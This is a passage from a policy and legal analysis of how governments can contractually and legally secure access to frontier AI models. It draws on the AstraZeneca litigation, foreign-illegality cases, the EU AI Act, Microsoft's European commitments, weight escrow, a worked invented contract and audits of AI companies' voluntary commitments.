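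Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, argue that the reasoning behind the rule is faulty. Tompkinson and Bueno (2009), in *Enforcing agreements*, describe Court of Appeal decisions that distinguished *Walford* and enforced negotiation clauses. A duty to negotiate one cost or date within a detailed, binding contract is more likely to be enforced than a general promise to agree on a contract later.

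Lord Ackner also distinguished a promise to negotiate from a promise to use best endeavours, which courts can enforce. Companies that cannot guarantee a result often offer the second kind. The European Union accepted one from AstraZeneca and had to go to court over its meaning.

### The European Union against AstraZeneca

In August 2020 the EU ordered a COVID-19 vaccine that AstraZeneca was still testing. The European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), made on behalf of the member states with AstraZeneca's Swedish subsidiary, covered 300 million doses, with an option on 100 million more. AstraZeneca would supply them at cost, and the Commission agreed to pay €336 million towards the initial costs, two-thirds of it within five working days.

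AstraZeneca promised its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to build the capacity for these doses. The contract defined this as the effort a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine and the requirements of safety and efficacy. A judge could therefore compare AstraZeneca's conduct with that of a similar company. AstraZeneca also warranted that it had no other obligation that would prevent it from fully performing the contract.

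The estimated schedule was 120 million doses by the end of March 2021 and all 300 million by the end of June. AstraZeneca warned in January that it would fall short, and it delivered about 30 million by the end of March. After a formal attempt to settle, the Commission sued in Brussels, asking for 90 million doses by the end of June and a penalty of €10 per missing dose per day.

On 18 June the court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September. AstraZeneca would owe €10 for each dose missing at a deadline, up to €500 million. The penalty per dose was more than five times the €1.78 price that a Belgian minister had disclosed.

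The judge mainly criticised AstraZeneca for reserving a factory in Oxford for Britain, although the EU contract named the factory as a production site and its yield was twice that of the other sites. According to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), the judge found that a diligent company would not have done this, and that AstraZeneca had apparently broken its warranty deliberately. The efforts clause thus protected AstraZeneca less than it had expected. But the ruling was interim, and the court never reached a final judgment on the breach.

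Both sides claimed victory. According to DW, AstraZeneca emphasised that the court had given the EU no priority over its other customers. It had delivered more than 40 million doses since the end of March, so it needed to deliver fewer than 10 million more to comply. It did so by the end of June and paid no penalty, having supplied 99.5 million of the 300 million doses in the original schedule.

The two sides settled on 3 September, as the European Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021) announced. AstraZeneca made a "firm commitment" to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, nine months after the original date. The Commission's *Questions and Answers* lists the price reductions for late doses: 10 per cent for one month, 25 per cent for two and 40 per cent for three or more. AstraZeneca owed no reduction if it could prove the delay was beyond its reasonable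 control. At €1.78 a dose, the largest reduction was about 71 cents, far less than the court's €10.

The lawsuit against AstraZeneca shows that a government can enforce an imprecise promise if the contract includes facts a court can check, such as a named factory. The court order came faster than in most commercial litigation, but still five months after AstraZeneca's warning. A government with a contractual right to test an AI model before release would probably need an emergency injunction within days, because a court could no longer order the promised test once the model was released.

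### What a court can order

In English law, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages. The court tries to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other party had performed. In the earlier invented example, access was worth $1,000 million to the country, the price on delivery was $500 million and the fallback was worth $400 million. If the company refused, without an excuse, to deliver, the country would lose $100 million. If the country had become dependent on the model, so that its fallback was worth only $200 million, it would lose $300 million.

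In practice, the country would probably recover less, because it would have to prove what access was worth, and software suppliers usually limit their liability by contract, often to about a year's fees. The AstraZeneca contract also limited the company's liability, though the details are redacted in the published version. An official should compare the limit with the country's likely loss. They should also check which company is signing, because a local subsidiary may have few assets, and a judgment against it does not automatically bind the parent.

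A court can also order a supplier to keep supplying. During the 1973 oil crisis, VIP Petroleum tried to end a ten-year agreement to supply Sky Petroleum's filling stations. Sky could not find petrol elsewhere, and an English judge ordered VIP to keep supplying it until trial. A government whose emergency service depended on one frontier model could make a similar argument. The company would probably reply that the country could use a competitor's model. Having several suppliers therefore makes a country safer in practice but weakens its case for such an order.

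### Contracts with international arbitration

A company and a government can agree to send disputes to arbitrators if the company distrusts the government's courts or the government prefers not to sue in California. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions. The United States has no comparable treaty in force for foreign court judgments.

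*Texaco v Libya* (1977) is the best-known example of arbitrators enforcing a contract against a state. Two American oil companies had obtained fourteen concessions from Libya between 1955 and 1968, according to TransLex, a database of transnational commercial law. Libya nationalised their interests in 1973 and 1974 and refused to take part in the arbitration, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a French law professor, René-Jean Dupuy, as sole arbitrator.

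Dupuy held that international law could partly govern a contract between a state and a company if the parties chose it. The concessions referred to principles of international law, provided for arbitration, and barred Libya from altering the companies' rights without their consent. These terms did not make the concessions treaties. The companies could use international law to defend their contractual rights, but did not otherwise become equal to states.

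An arbitrator ordered Libya to perform its contracts with two American oil companies. Libya settled later that year by agreeing to supply the companies with crude oil worth $152 million. Another arbitrator heard a similar case, *LIAMCO v Libya*, in 1977. LIAMCO, a third American company, asked for its concessions back or, failing that, about $208 million plus interest. The arbitrator held that restoring the concessions was impossible and awarded the company about $80 million. Arbitrators award money more often than they order performance, since they cannot force a government to return an oilfield.

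In a dispute over access to AI, the government would usually bring the claim. It could win damages from OpenAI and ask an American court to enforce the award against OpenAI's property. Arbitrators could not order the Commerce Department to issue an export licence, because the department would not have agreed to the arbitration. An American court would also be unlikely to enforce an award requiring OpenAI to break American law.

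### When Washington forbids delivery

In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, under an authorisation scheme that the EU had introduced in January. Australia's contract with AstraZeneca gave it no claim against Italy. Australia managed because a factory in Melbourne was about to start producing the same vaccine. A country that depends on remote access to a frontier model has no comparable domestic supply to fall back on.

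The leading English case on foreign bans is *Ralli Bros* (1920). An English firm had agreed to pay £50 a ton to ship jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, with part of the money due in Spain. Spanish law then limited the charge to 875 pesetas a ton. The Court of Appeal refused to make the firm pay more than the legal maximum in Spain. English courts still refuse to enforce an obligation if performing it has become illegal where it must be performed.

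Illegality suspends a contractual obligation only to the extent that performing it would be illegal, as Mondaq's *High Court finds UK broker did not breach contract* explains. The June 2026 directive barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, so under this rule a contract covering Anthropic's other models would still have bound the company.

The excuse is also a "narrow gateway" that normally does not help if the illegal act takes place outside the place of performance, according to a judgment quoted in Conflict of Laws' *Foreign illegality and English courts*, though some recent decisions are hard to reconcile with this view. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Limitations to Ralli Bros rule on illegality at place of performance* (2025) describes a case in which the High Court considered only the place of performance, which was Switzerland, where a payment was due.

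The place of performance is harder to identify for remote use of an AI model. If a company must serve British users from a data centre in Virginia, an American ban clearly affects performance there. If the contract requires it to use a data centre in Britain, the British government could argue that performance is still lawful where it takes place. The company might then owe damages under English law for obeying American law. It would almost certainly pay the British government damages rather than provide the model, because wilful violations of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

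A company may also have to seek a licence before it can claim the excuse. In 2024 the Court of Appeal considered a bank that had relied on American sanctions to withhold payment. The bank could not use the *Ralli Bros* rule because it had not made reasonable efforts to obtain an American licence, according to Solicitors Journal's *Navigating financial sanctions in English law disputes*. Since the June directive required a licence, a company in Anthropic's position would presumably need to apply for one on the ally's behalf.

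An informal request, such as the one the White House reportedly made about AISI in September 2026, is a weaker excuse. If AISI had held a contractual right to test the new models, the request alone would not have made testing illegal, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed another defence. The contract would also have given them a reason to refuse the request or ask for a formal order, which the government would have had to justify under a statute.

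That other defence would probably be a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. English law has no general rule of this kind, so the defence depends on the clause's wording. A clause that covers any "act of government" may excuse a company that follows an informal request, but one limited to binding orders probably will not.

A force majeure clause may require the company to make reasonable efforts to overcome the obstacle. In *RTI v MUR* (2024), sanctions made it difficult for a shipping customer to pay in dollars, so the customer offered euros. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner did not have to accept them, because the contract required dollars. By the same reasoning, a company could refuse a country's proposal for some other form of access during a ban, unless the contract already provided for it.

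If a ban removes the basis of the whole agreement, English law may treat the contract as frustrated, which ends it automatically. An 18-day interruption would not frustrate a four-year contract, but a permanent ban in the first year might. The Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 lets the customer recover advance payments, although the court may allow the supplier to keep some of the money for expenses. The parties can agree on a different rule, so a country that pays in advance should check whether the contract removes this right.

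A bank guarantee can fail for the same reason as the contract it secures. Walker Morris' *The impact of Russian sanctions on the performance of English contracts* describes a contractor that stopped building a fertiliser plant because of EU sanctions. The customer demanded payment from the banks that had guaranteed the work. The banks argued that EU sanctions also prohibited them from paying in France and Italy, and the High Court agreed in 2025. An ally worried about American restrictions should therefore choose a guarantor that can lawfully pay while those restrictions are in force.

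Choosing American law would usually favor the company, because American courts commonly excuse a party when a government order makes performance impracticable, unless the contract assigns that party the risk. A country could ask the company to accept the risk and pay compensation if an order prevents it from performing, but the company would probably charge more.

Parties cannot rely on English law to enforce a contract meant to evade a ban they know about. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Enforcing Contracts Whose Performance May Be Illegal*, the parties in *Regazzoni v Sethia* planned to send jute bags from India to South Africa although Indian law prohibited it, and the English courts refused to enforce the contract. An ally and an AI company that secretly arranged access through a third country during an export ban could expect the same result.

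### Whether the signing state is bound

A government can also break its promises, and English law gives it some freedom to do so. In 1918 a Swedish shipping company asked Britain to promise not to detain its ship, the *Amphitrite*. The British Legation in Stockholm promised to release the ship if at least 60 per cent of its cargo was approved goods. Britain kept the promise on the first voyage but not on the second. The owners sold the ship to avoid further losses, and sued.

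In the *Amphitrite* case of 1921, Mr Justice Rowlatt held that a ship's Swedish owners had no enforceable contract with the British government. He distinguished between a commercial contract, which binds the government, and an assurance about how it will use its public powers. He reasoned that the government could not contract away its freedom to act for the welfare of the state. Lawyers dispute how far this principle extends, but the distinction is useful for an AI agreement. A ministry that agrees to buy a million software licences has to pay for them, but a minister's promise never to tighten copyright law has much less legal value, and Parliament could legislate regardless.

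Arbitration can bind the signing state more tightly than the company. Libya had promised not to change the oil companies' rights without their consent, and the arbitrator, Dupuy, held it to that promise even though it had acted through legislation. An AI company building a data centre may ask for a similar clause on taxes or planning rules. The country could then have to pay compensation for changing its own law, while the company might owe nothing if American law stopped it from supplying the model.

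The AstraZeneca contract was similarly uneven. The company promised its best reasonable efforts, whereas the EU governments had fixed duties to pay. If they paid late, they owed interest at five percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate, and AstraZeneca could suspend its work for them after giving notice. The governments also agreed to cover most claims from people injured by the vaccine. Governments accepted such terms because they urgently needed a scarce product, and a country may feel the same need for a frontier model.

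### The EU AI Act

Statutes can bind a company even if it has promised the country nothing. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever those companies are based. Their duties under the Act began in August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

All of these companies must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Those that sell proprietary models must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. Companies have further duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks,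 protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the company's software interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

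These are stronger rights than AISI has under its voluntary agreements. A company that refuses to let AISI test a model loses some goodwill, but it risks a fine if it refuses the Commission. The Commission's power to evaluate depends on a connection with the European market, however. It does not entitle EU officials to use a model that a company supplies only to selected American organisations, so the Act was little help to ENISA in getting Anthropic's Mythos.

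The Act cannot force a company to offer its models in Europe either. A company that finds the duties too burdensome can release a model there later than elsewhere, or not at all. The Commission's most severe measure, ordering a model off the market, would also deprive Europeans of it. If an American order forbade the company to give foreign officials access, the company would have to choose between prosecution at home and a European fine, possibly followed by withdrawal from Europe.

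Smaller markets have less influence over AI companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for OpenAI or Google. Korea could raise the fine, but companies might then question whether the Korean market justified the cost.

### Britain's order to Apple

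In January 2025 Britain's Home Office reportedly used British law to order Apple, an American company, to provide access to data protected by its strongest iCloud encryption, including the data of users outside Britain. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows ministers to order a company to maintain the technical ability to give the authorities access to users' data. The law prohibits a company from revealing such an order without permission, and the government would not confirm that it had issued one.

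Apple stopped offering the encryption feature to new British users in February, though customers elsewhere kept it. It challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and did not announce any means of access for the Home Office.

Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, then said that access to Americans' data would seriously violate their privacy, and asked lawyers whether the order breached an agreement between the United States and Britain on access to data. President Trump compared the British demand to something you hear about with China. In August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Home Office reportedly issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data.

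Although Britain had a statute and a large market, Apple withdrew the feature and the US government persuaded Britain to narrow its demand. A British law requiring AI companies to submit their models for testing would be easier to defend than the demand on Apple, because it would not expose Americans' private messages. The US government might still object if the tests revealed American security secrets or delayed American products. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. A country that uses its law to obtain a model could therefore provoke the export restrictions it fears.

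### The instruments compared

The table assumes English law for the memorandum and the state contract. It includes a treaty with the United States for comparison because only an agreement with the US government can bind that government.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Where a claim is heard | What the country can win | If Washington blocks delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Nobody, if the text excludes legal effect | No court | Nothing by legal action | No remedy |
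| State contract | The company that signs; the state, on commercial terms | The courts named in the contract | Damages, or sometimes an order to supply | The company is usually excused; the country may recover advance payments |
| Contract with international arbitration | The company that signs; the state, sometimes even against changes in its own law | The agreed tribunal; national courts enforce the award | Usually damages | The company is usually excused, and the tribunal has no power over Washington |
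| Statute, such as the EU AI Act | Companies that sell in the market | The regulator, then the courts | Information, tests, fines or withdrawal of a product | The law cannot compel supply, and the company may leave the market |
| Treaty with the United States | Both governments | Whatever forum the treaty provides, often only consultation | Whatever the governments have promised | Washington may be breaking its own promise, unless the treaty allows the restriction |

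## Writing terms for interruption, notice and change of policy

AI companies' standard terms leave the customer with nearly all the risk of a government ban. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Bristows, summarises a Queen Mary University of London study of these terms. Many companies can end the contract whenever they choose, change the list of countries they serve, or suspend the service when the law requires it. A government order often excuses the company from delivering the service, but the customer usually still has to pay.

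In Bristows' experience, companies will negotiate these terms if the deal is large or strategic enough. A government contract may qualify, but the company will charge for some clauses and refuse others, so an official needs to know what each one is worth.

### Notice and incidents

If a company retires a model or leaves a market by choice, it can give six or twelve months' notice. It will resist a long notice period mainly because an old model occupies chips that the company wants for new ones.

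A government order may leave no time for notice. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the directive of June 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) presents the case for such haste, which is that officials who fear a dangerous export should stop it first and argue about the technical merits later.

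The customer therefore needs to hear about an order before it arrives. Spencer Fane recommends that the company state at signing that no export control action is pending or threatened against its models, and promise to tell the customer promptly if that changes. A company will not want to report its private talks with American officials to a foreign government, but it may agree to report written warnings and orders where the law allows.

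An incident clause covers security failures, such as a theft of customer data or a new way around a model's safeguards. To get the June controls lifted, Anthropic promised to inform the US government of malicious activity. An ally could ask for the same promise, with a deadline. The clause could follow the EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, which requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. A company will want the deadline to run only from when it has confirmed the incident, and it will be reluctant to describe a flaw it has not yet fixed. A brief early warning with the details later should meet both concerns.

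### Release dates and early testing

An equal-release clause protects a small market from neglect by obliging the company to offer a model there on the day it goes on general sale in the United States. The company will ask for exceptions where local law or a shortage of computing capacity prevents a launch. The capacity exception is dangerous because capacity is nearly always short, but the country could accept it on condition that the company also rations American customers.

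The clause, like the equal-access guarantee Leicht proposed, gives little protection against an American order aimed at foreigners. Anthropic may now find such an order easier to obey. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July after introducing a way to verify users' nationality, although Spencer Fane's detailed account of the settlement doesn't mention such a system.

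A testing clause should specify how many working days before release testers get access, which version they receive, and whether they can switch off its safeguards. Companies will resist terms that let a foreign agency delay a launch, because a competitor may launch first. They may accept outside testing that runs alongside their own final tests. The clause should also excuse the company from providing access only if it receives a binding order, not an informal request like the one reported in September 2026.

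### Licences and lawsuits

Bristows suggests that the company find out whether its product needs an export licence and obtain one if it does, while the customer promises to respect the licence's conditions. This division is sensible because the company knows the model and already deals with the Commerce Department. The company can promise to apply within, say, two working days, but not that the department will agree.

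Companies will fight harder against a duty to challenge orders in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It would also be suing officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model. Negotiation may also be quicker. Anthropic settled the June dispute in much less time than it took to win its lawsuit against the Pentagon. A good clause would let the company negotiate first and require it to sue only if the ban lasted longer than an agreed period, such as 30 days.

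### Refunds, exit and a change of owner

Software contracts usually give credits for short outages and let the customer end the contract after a very long one. Spencer Fane points out that the length of the June shutdown fell between the two. The firm advises remedies that increase with the length of the interruption: notice, lower fees, help with moving to another supplier, and finally a right to end the contract.

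Terms.Law, a Californian legal site, advises companies to reserve the right to suspend service immediately, without liability or credits, if they believe in good faith that continuing may violate export law. No company will give up this right, but a country can negotiate consequences for its use. Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem* proposes a compromise in which the customer gets no credits for a legally required suspension, but stops paying after a set time and can leave with a refund of prepaid fees after a longer one.

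Terms.Law also recommends defining the service by what it does. If the contract promises a named model and Washington bans that model, the company may owe nothing. If the contract instead promises a system that finds software flaws with a stated accuracy, the company has to supply a replacement. Companies will want to avoid guaranteeing a level of quality, since their next-best model may not reach it.

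A customer can move to a competitor more quickly if it owns its prompts, logs and training examples and can export them at any time. It also needs the contract to require the company's help with the move, because the company has no other reason to give it. Companies will usually hand over the customer's own data but not a model they have adapted for the customer, because that would mean giving away the model's weights.

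A change of shareholders does not end a contract under English law, because the company that signed it still exists. But a restructuring could move the models and staff to another company in the group, leaving the signatory with nothing to deliver. The country should ask for a guarantee from the parent company and a promise that any successor will take over the contract. The company will refuse to let a customer veto a merger, but it may let the country end the contract if the country objects to the new owner.

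### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft has accepted one of the hardest of these clauses. In April 2025 it promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order by all legal means, including in court (Microsoft, 2025). It also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the American parent and all its subsidiaries. A year later, two Microsoft executives reported in *One year on* that it had done so (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026).

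Microsoft also planned for defeat in court. It would keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the continuity plans would take effect "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune.

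A country copying these terms for an AI contract should change what triggers them. An export control directive comes from a government department, and the June controls ended before any court had ruled on them, so a right to use back-up code should begin after a fixed number of days without service. The promise to contest orders should also be broader, because a ban on one model, or on foreign users, might not count as suspending cloud operations in Europe.

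The critics' main objection is that Microsoft must obey American law if it loses in court. In 2025 Anton Carniaux, the general counsel of Microsoft France, told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that European data would never go to the US government, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. French deputies questioned his colleagues under oath in May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether Microsoft would have to hand over data once it had exhausted its appeals. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, replied that the company contests such requests and had never given up data from European public administrations. Chatelain took the lack of a direct answer as a yes. The hearing was mainly about data, but a company that loses a case over a suspension order would also have to choose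 whether to obey.

Critics also cite the International Criminal Court. After the Trump administration sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Microsoft had to deactivate his email account, according to an Associated Press story relayed by the Bulgarian outlet Evrokom. Microsoft has said it never suspended services to the court itself. Even if the critics are right, the promise to contest orders might not have applied, because the sanctions targeted a person.

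Nextcloud's *Microsoft sovereign cloud for Europe* compares Microsoft's code in Switzerland to the keys of an F-15 fighter jet. Nobody can fly the jet for long without the manufacturer's technicians and spare parts. Nextcloud sells competing software, but the objection is reasonable for a cloud with hundreds of services that need constant updates. It applies less to an AI model, which can keep running without updates once the country has the weights.

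Some governments want more than promises. In July 2026, Ireland postponed a Microsoft contract worth about €1 billion during a debate about its dependence on American suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026), which cites The Register.

### Running the model on local servers

A country can ask the company to run its model in a local data centre. This keeps data in the country and protects the service if international connections fail, but the company must still comply with American export law. The June directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so moving the servers to London or Tokyo would have made no difference. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company's duties may also cover indirect use, such as an office program that sends requests to the model in the background. Shipping the weights abroad may itself require a licence,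 and American rules can still apply to the copy after it arrives.

Local hosting helps more if the company cannot switch the model off. A Google representative told the French deputies that the company already sells fully disconnected systems that include AI, and that they are popular in defence and finance. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel describe a similar Microsoft service on hardware the customer owns. An official should ask which models these systems include, since even a long catalogue may lack the newest ones.

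A local operator can provide further protection. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, a cloud business that uses Google's technology, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. The US government could still stop Google from supplying updates, but Google could not order S3NS to close. According to Google's representative, developing the service and meeting France's security standard took five years, so a government that wants such an arrangement has to start long before a crisis.

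Companies have strong reasons to keep their weights at home. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A thief could sell access to the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company could not recall the copy. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

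Special chips can reduce this risk by keeping the weights encrypted while the model runs, so the host can use the model but not copy it. But the company then holds the key, and Washington can order the company to withhold it. One compromise is a key that works for 90 days without renewal. The company would keep long-term control, and the country would have three months to negotiate or move to another model.

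### Weights held by a third party

Software customers sometimes ask for escrow, in which an independent custodian holds a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An AI company could deposit encrypted weights in the same way. The contract would require a new deposit with every major release and specify when the custodian must hand over the weights, for example after 14 days without service. It could also limit use of the weights to essential public services and split the key between the custodian and the government, so that neither could decrypt them alone.

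Microsoft's Swiss repository is the nearest precedent for escrow, but Microsoft promised to store its code there and did not mention model weights. No leading company is publicly known to have placed a frontier model in escrow. Export controls may require a licence for the deposit if the custodian is outside the United States, and a later American order could forbid the company to help with the release. The country should ask the company to obtain permission for both the deposit and the release before signing. If the American government refuses, the country will know before it signs that it cannot rely on the guarantee.

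### A tested fallback

A country can run a second model on its own servers without the first company's permission, but an untested model may not work when officials need it. The head of the monitoring company APIContext told SC Media UK that many organisations had set their software to use Anthropic's latest model automatically. When the model disappeared, the software stopped doing its work without alerting anyone.

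Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check every model name and automatic route in their systems, because a supposed fallback may still lead to the banned model. It adds that the replacement may need fresh approval under the customer's own rules on data and safety. A ministry can find these problems in advance by moving real work to the fallback for a day every few months. Spencer Fane expects that customers may also start requiring suppliers to show that they can switch models.

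### A cyber-defence contract put to the test

The following contract is invented, including all its sums and time limits, though its terms on fees and exit follow the advice of Spencer Fane and Terms.Law. A national cyber-defence agency pays an American company $36.5 million a year, or $100,000 a day, for a frontier model that finds flaws in government software. The company agrees to these terms:

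- It reports a binding order within an hour, and an informal government request that affects the agency within 24 hours.
- The agency can test each new model for 15 working days before release. The company pays $2 million if it misses this window without a binding order.
- Fees stop on the first day of an interruption, and the agency can leave after 14 days.
- The company gives 60 days' notice of a policy change that affects the service, and keeps the old version running during that time.
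- If the model's performance on 200 sample tasks falls, the fee falls in proportion.

The agency also spends $3 million a year on a fallback model with published weights, which it runs on its own servers and tests every quarter.

Suppose an export control directive shuts down the main model worldwide for 18 days. Without any model, the agency loses $400,000 a day in extra staff and delayed repairs, or $7.2 million over the 18 days. The fallback does two-thirds of the work, reducing the loss to $2.4 million. The agency also saves $1.8 million in fees, so it ends up $0.6 million worse off, before counting the yearly cost of the fallback. The fallback saves $4.8 million in this shutdown, so it pays for itself if a similar shutdown happens about once every 19 months.

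Next, the White House asks the company not to share a new model with foreign testers until American officials have examined it. The company reports the request within a day, so the agency's government has a chance to object in Washington. The company then releases the model without the agency's tests and owes $2 million, or 5.5 per cent of a year's fees. English courts will enforce such a fixed payment unless it is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. The company may still prefer to pay rather than offend the White House. The agency then has to start its tests when attackers may already have the model.

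Finally, the company changes its safety policy and tightens its filters. This can harm defenders, because they study the same attack code as criminals. Spencer Fane advises customers to settle in the contract whether stricter filters imposed by a government count as a material change in the service. The model used to complete 160 of the 200 sample tasks and now completes 120, so the fee falls by a quarter, or $25,000 a day. If the agency needs 120 days to move, it can use the old version for the first 60 days and pay the reduced fee for the remaining 60, saving $1.5 million. If Washington required the new filters immediately, the company could not keep the old version running.

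A looser policy is harder to detect. If the company stopped commissioning outside tests before release, the model's score on the sample tasks might not change, so the agency would need a separate clause requiring outside tests. The company would probably refuse to freeze its whole policy for one customer, but it might commit to a few specific practices.

| Term | Shutdown of 18 days | Loss of early testing | Stricter safety filters |
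|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, for comparison | Agency pays $1.8 million for no service | No right to test | Company can usually change the service |
| Notice | Within an hour of the order | Within a day of the request | 60 days, with the old version still running |
| Equal release date | Nothing, since Americans also lose access | Nothing, if the release date is the same | Nothing, if the filters apply everywhere |
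| Testing window | Nothing | A claim for breach, but no test before release | Early sight of the filters, if they come with a new model |
| Incident notification | Perhaps details of the flaw behind the order | Nothing | Perhaps the reason for the change |
| Licences and lawsuits | An application, probably without a decision in time | Nothing, since there is no order to contest | Nothing, unless a government order required the change |
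| Survival after a merger | Nothing | Nothing | A right to leave, if a new owner made the change |
| Refunds and credits | $1.8 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Exit and help with moving | A right to leave after 14 days | Nothing, unless the contract makes a missed test grounds for leaving | A right to leave, with the agency's data |
| Tested fallback | Two-thirds of the work continues | Nothing | A partial substitute during the move |

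The company might ask for 5 per cent more in return for stopping fees during a ban. That would cost the agency about $1.8 million a year, as much as it would save in an 18-day shutdown. Unless the agency expects a shutdown that long every year, it should give up that clause before early notice, the right to leave or the money for the fallback.

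## Checking whether companies keep their commitments

A refund or a right to leave helps a country only if it knows the company has broken its commitments. Everyone notices an 18-day shutdown, but a company can skip a safety test without any customer finding out. Most of what AI companies have promised governments concerns testing, security and sharing information. To check these promises, outsiders depend largely on what the companies publish.

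### The White House commitments

The most detailed audit covers eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangers, to share what they learned with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

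In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all 16 companies. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored the companies separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

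The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The companies that allied governments most want to deal with could therefore also show the most evidence of keeping their commitments.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two points out of three. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with a government, which they earned through their 2024 testing agreements with the American AI Safety Institute.

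A zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, since thieves could use the details. Google got no point for sharing information with a government, although Fortune (2025) reported that it had given earlier Gemini models to AISI for evaluation. High scores can also mislead. The average score for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies whose models produce neither passed automatically.

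The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report after six months on what it has done to meet each commitment and which of those actions it would not otherwise have taken. They also recommend stating in advance what evidence would count as success.

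The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, a newer index involving some of the same researchers, suggests that disclosure has got worse. Companies scored an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the questions and the companies had changed. The index also measures openness in general, not whether companies keep promises to governments.

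An official can use the same method on a smaller scale by turning each promise into a question with a definite answer. For Google's promise of "priority technical access", the question might be how many working days before release AISI received each new model. AISI knows the answer, and the British government could publish a yearly figure without revealing anything about the models. The government would have to record the reason for any gap in access, because a company might withhold a model at the White House's request rather than through neglect.

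### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Britain and South Korea obtained their own set of promises when they co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

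Companies had been slow to keep an earlier promise. At Britain's first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given AISI this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). AISI did later test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release. The Bletchley agreement had set no deadline, so there was no agreed point at which a company would be late.

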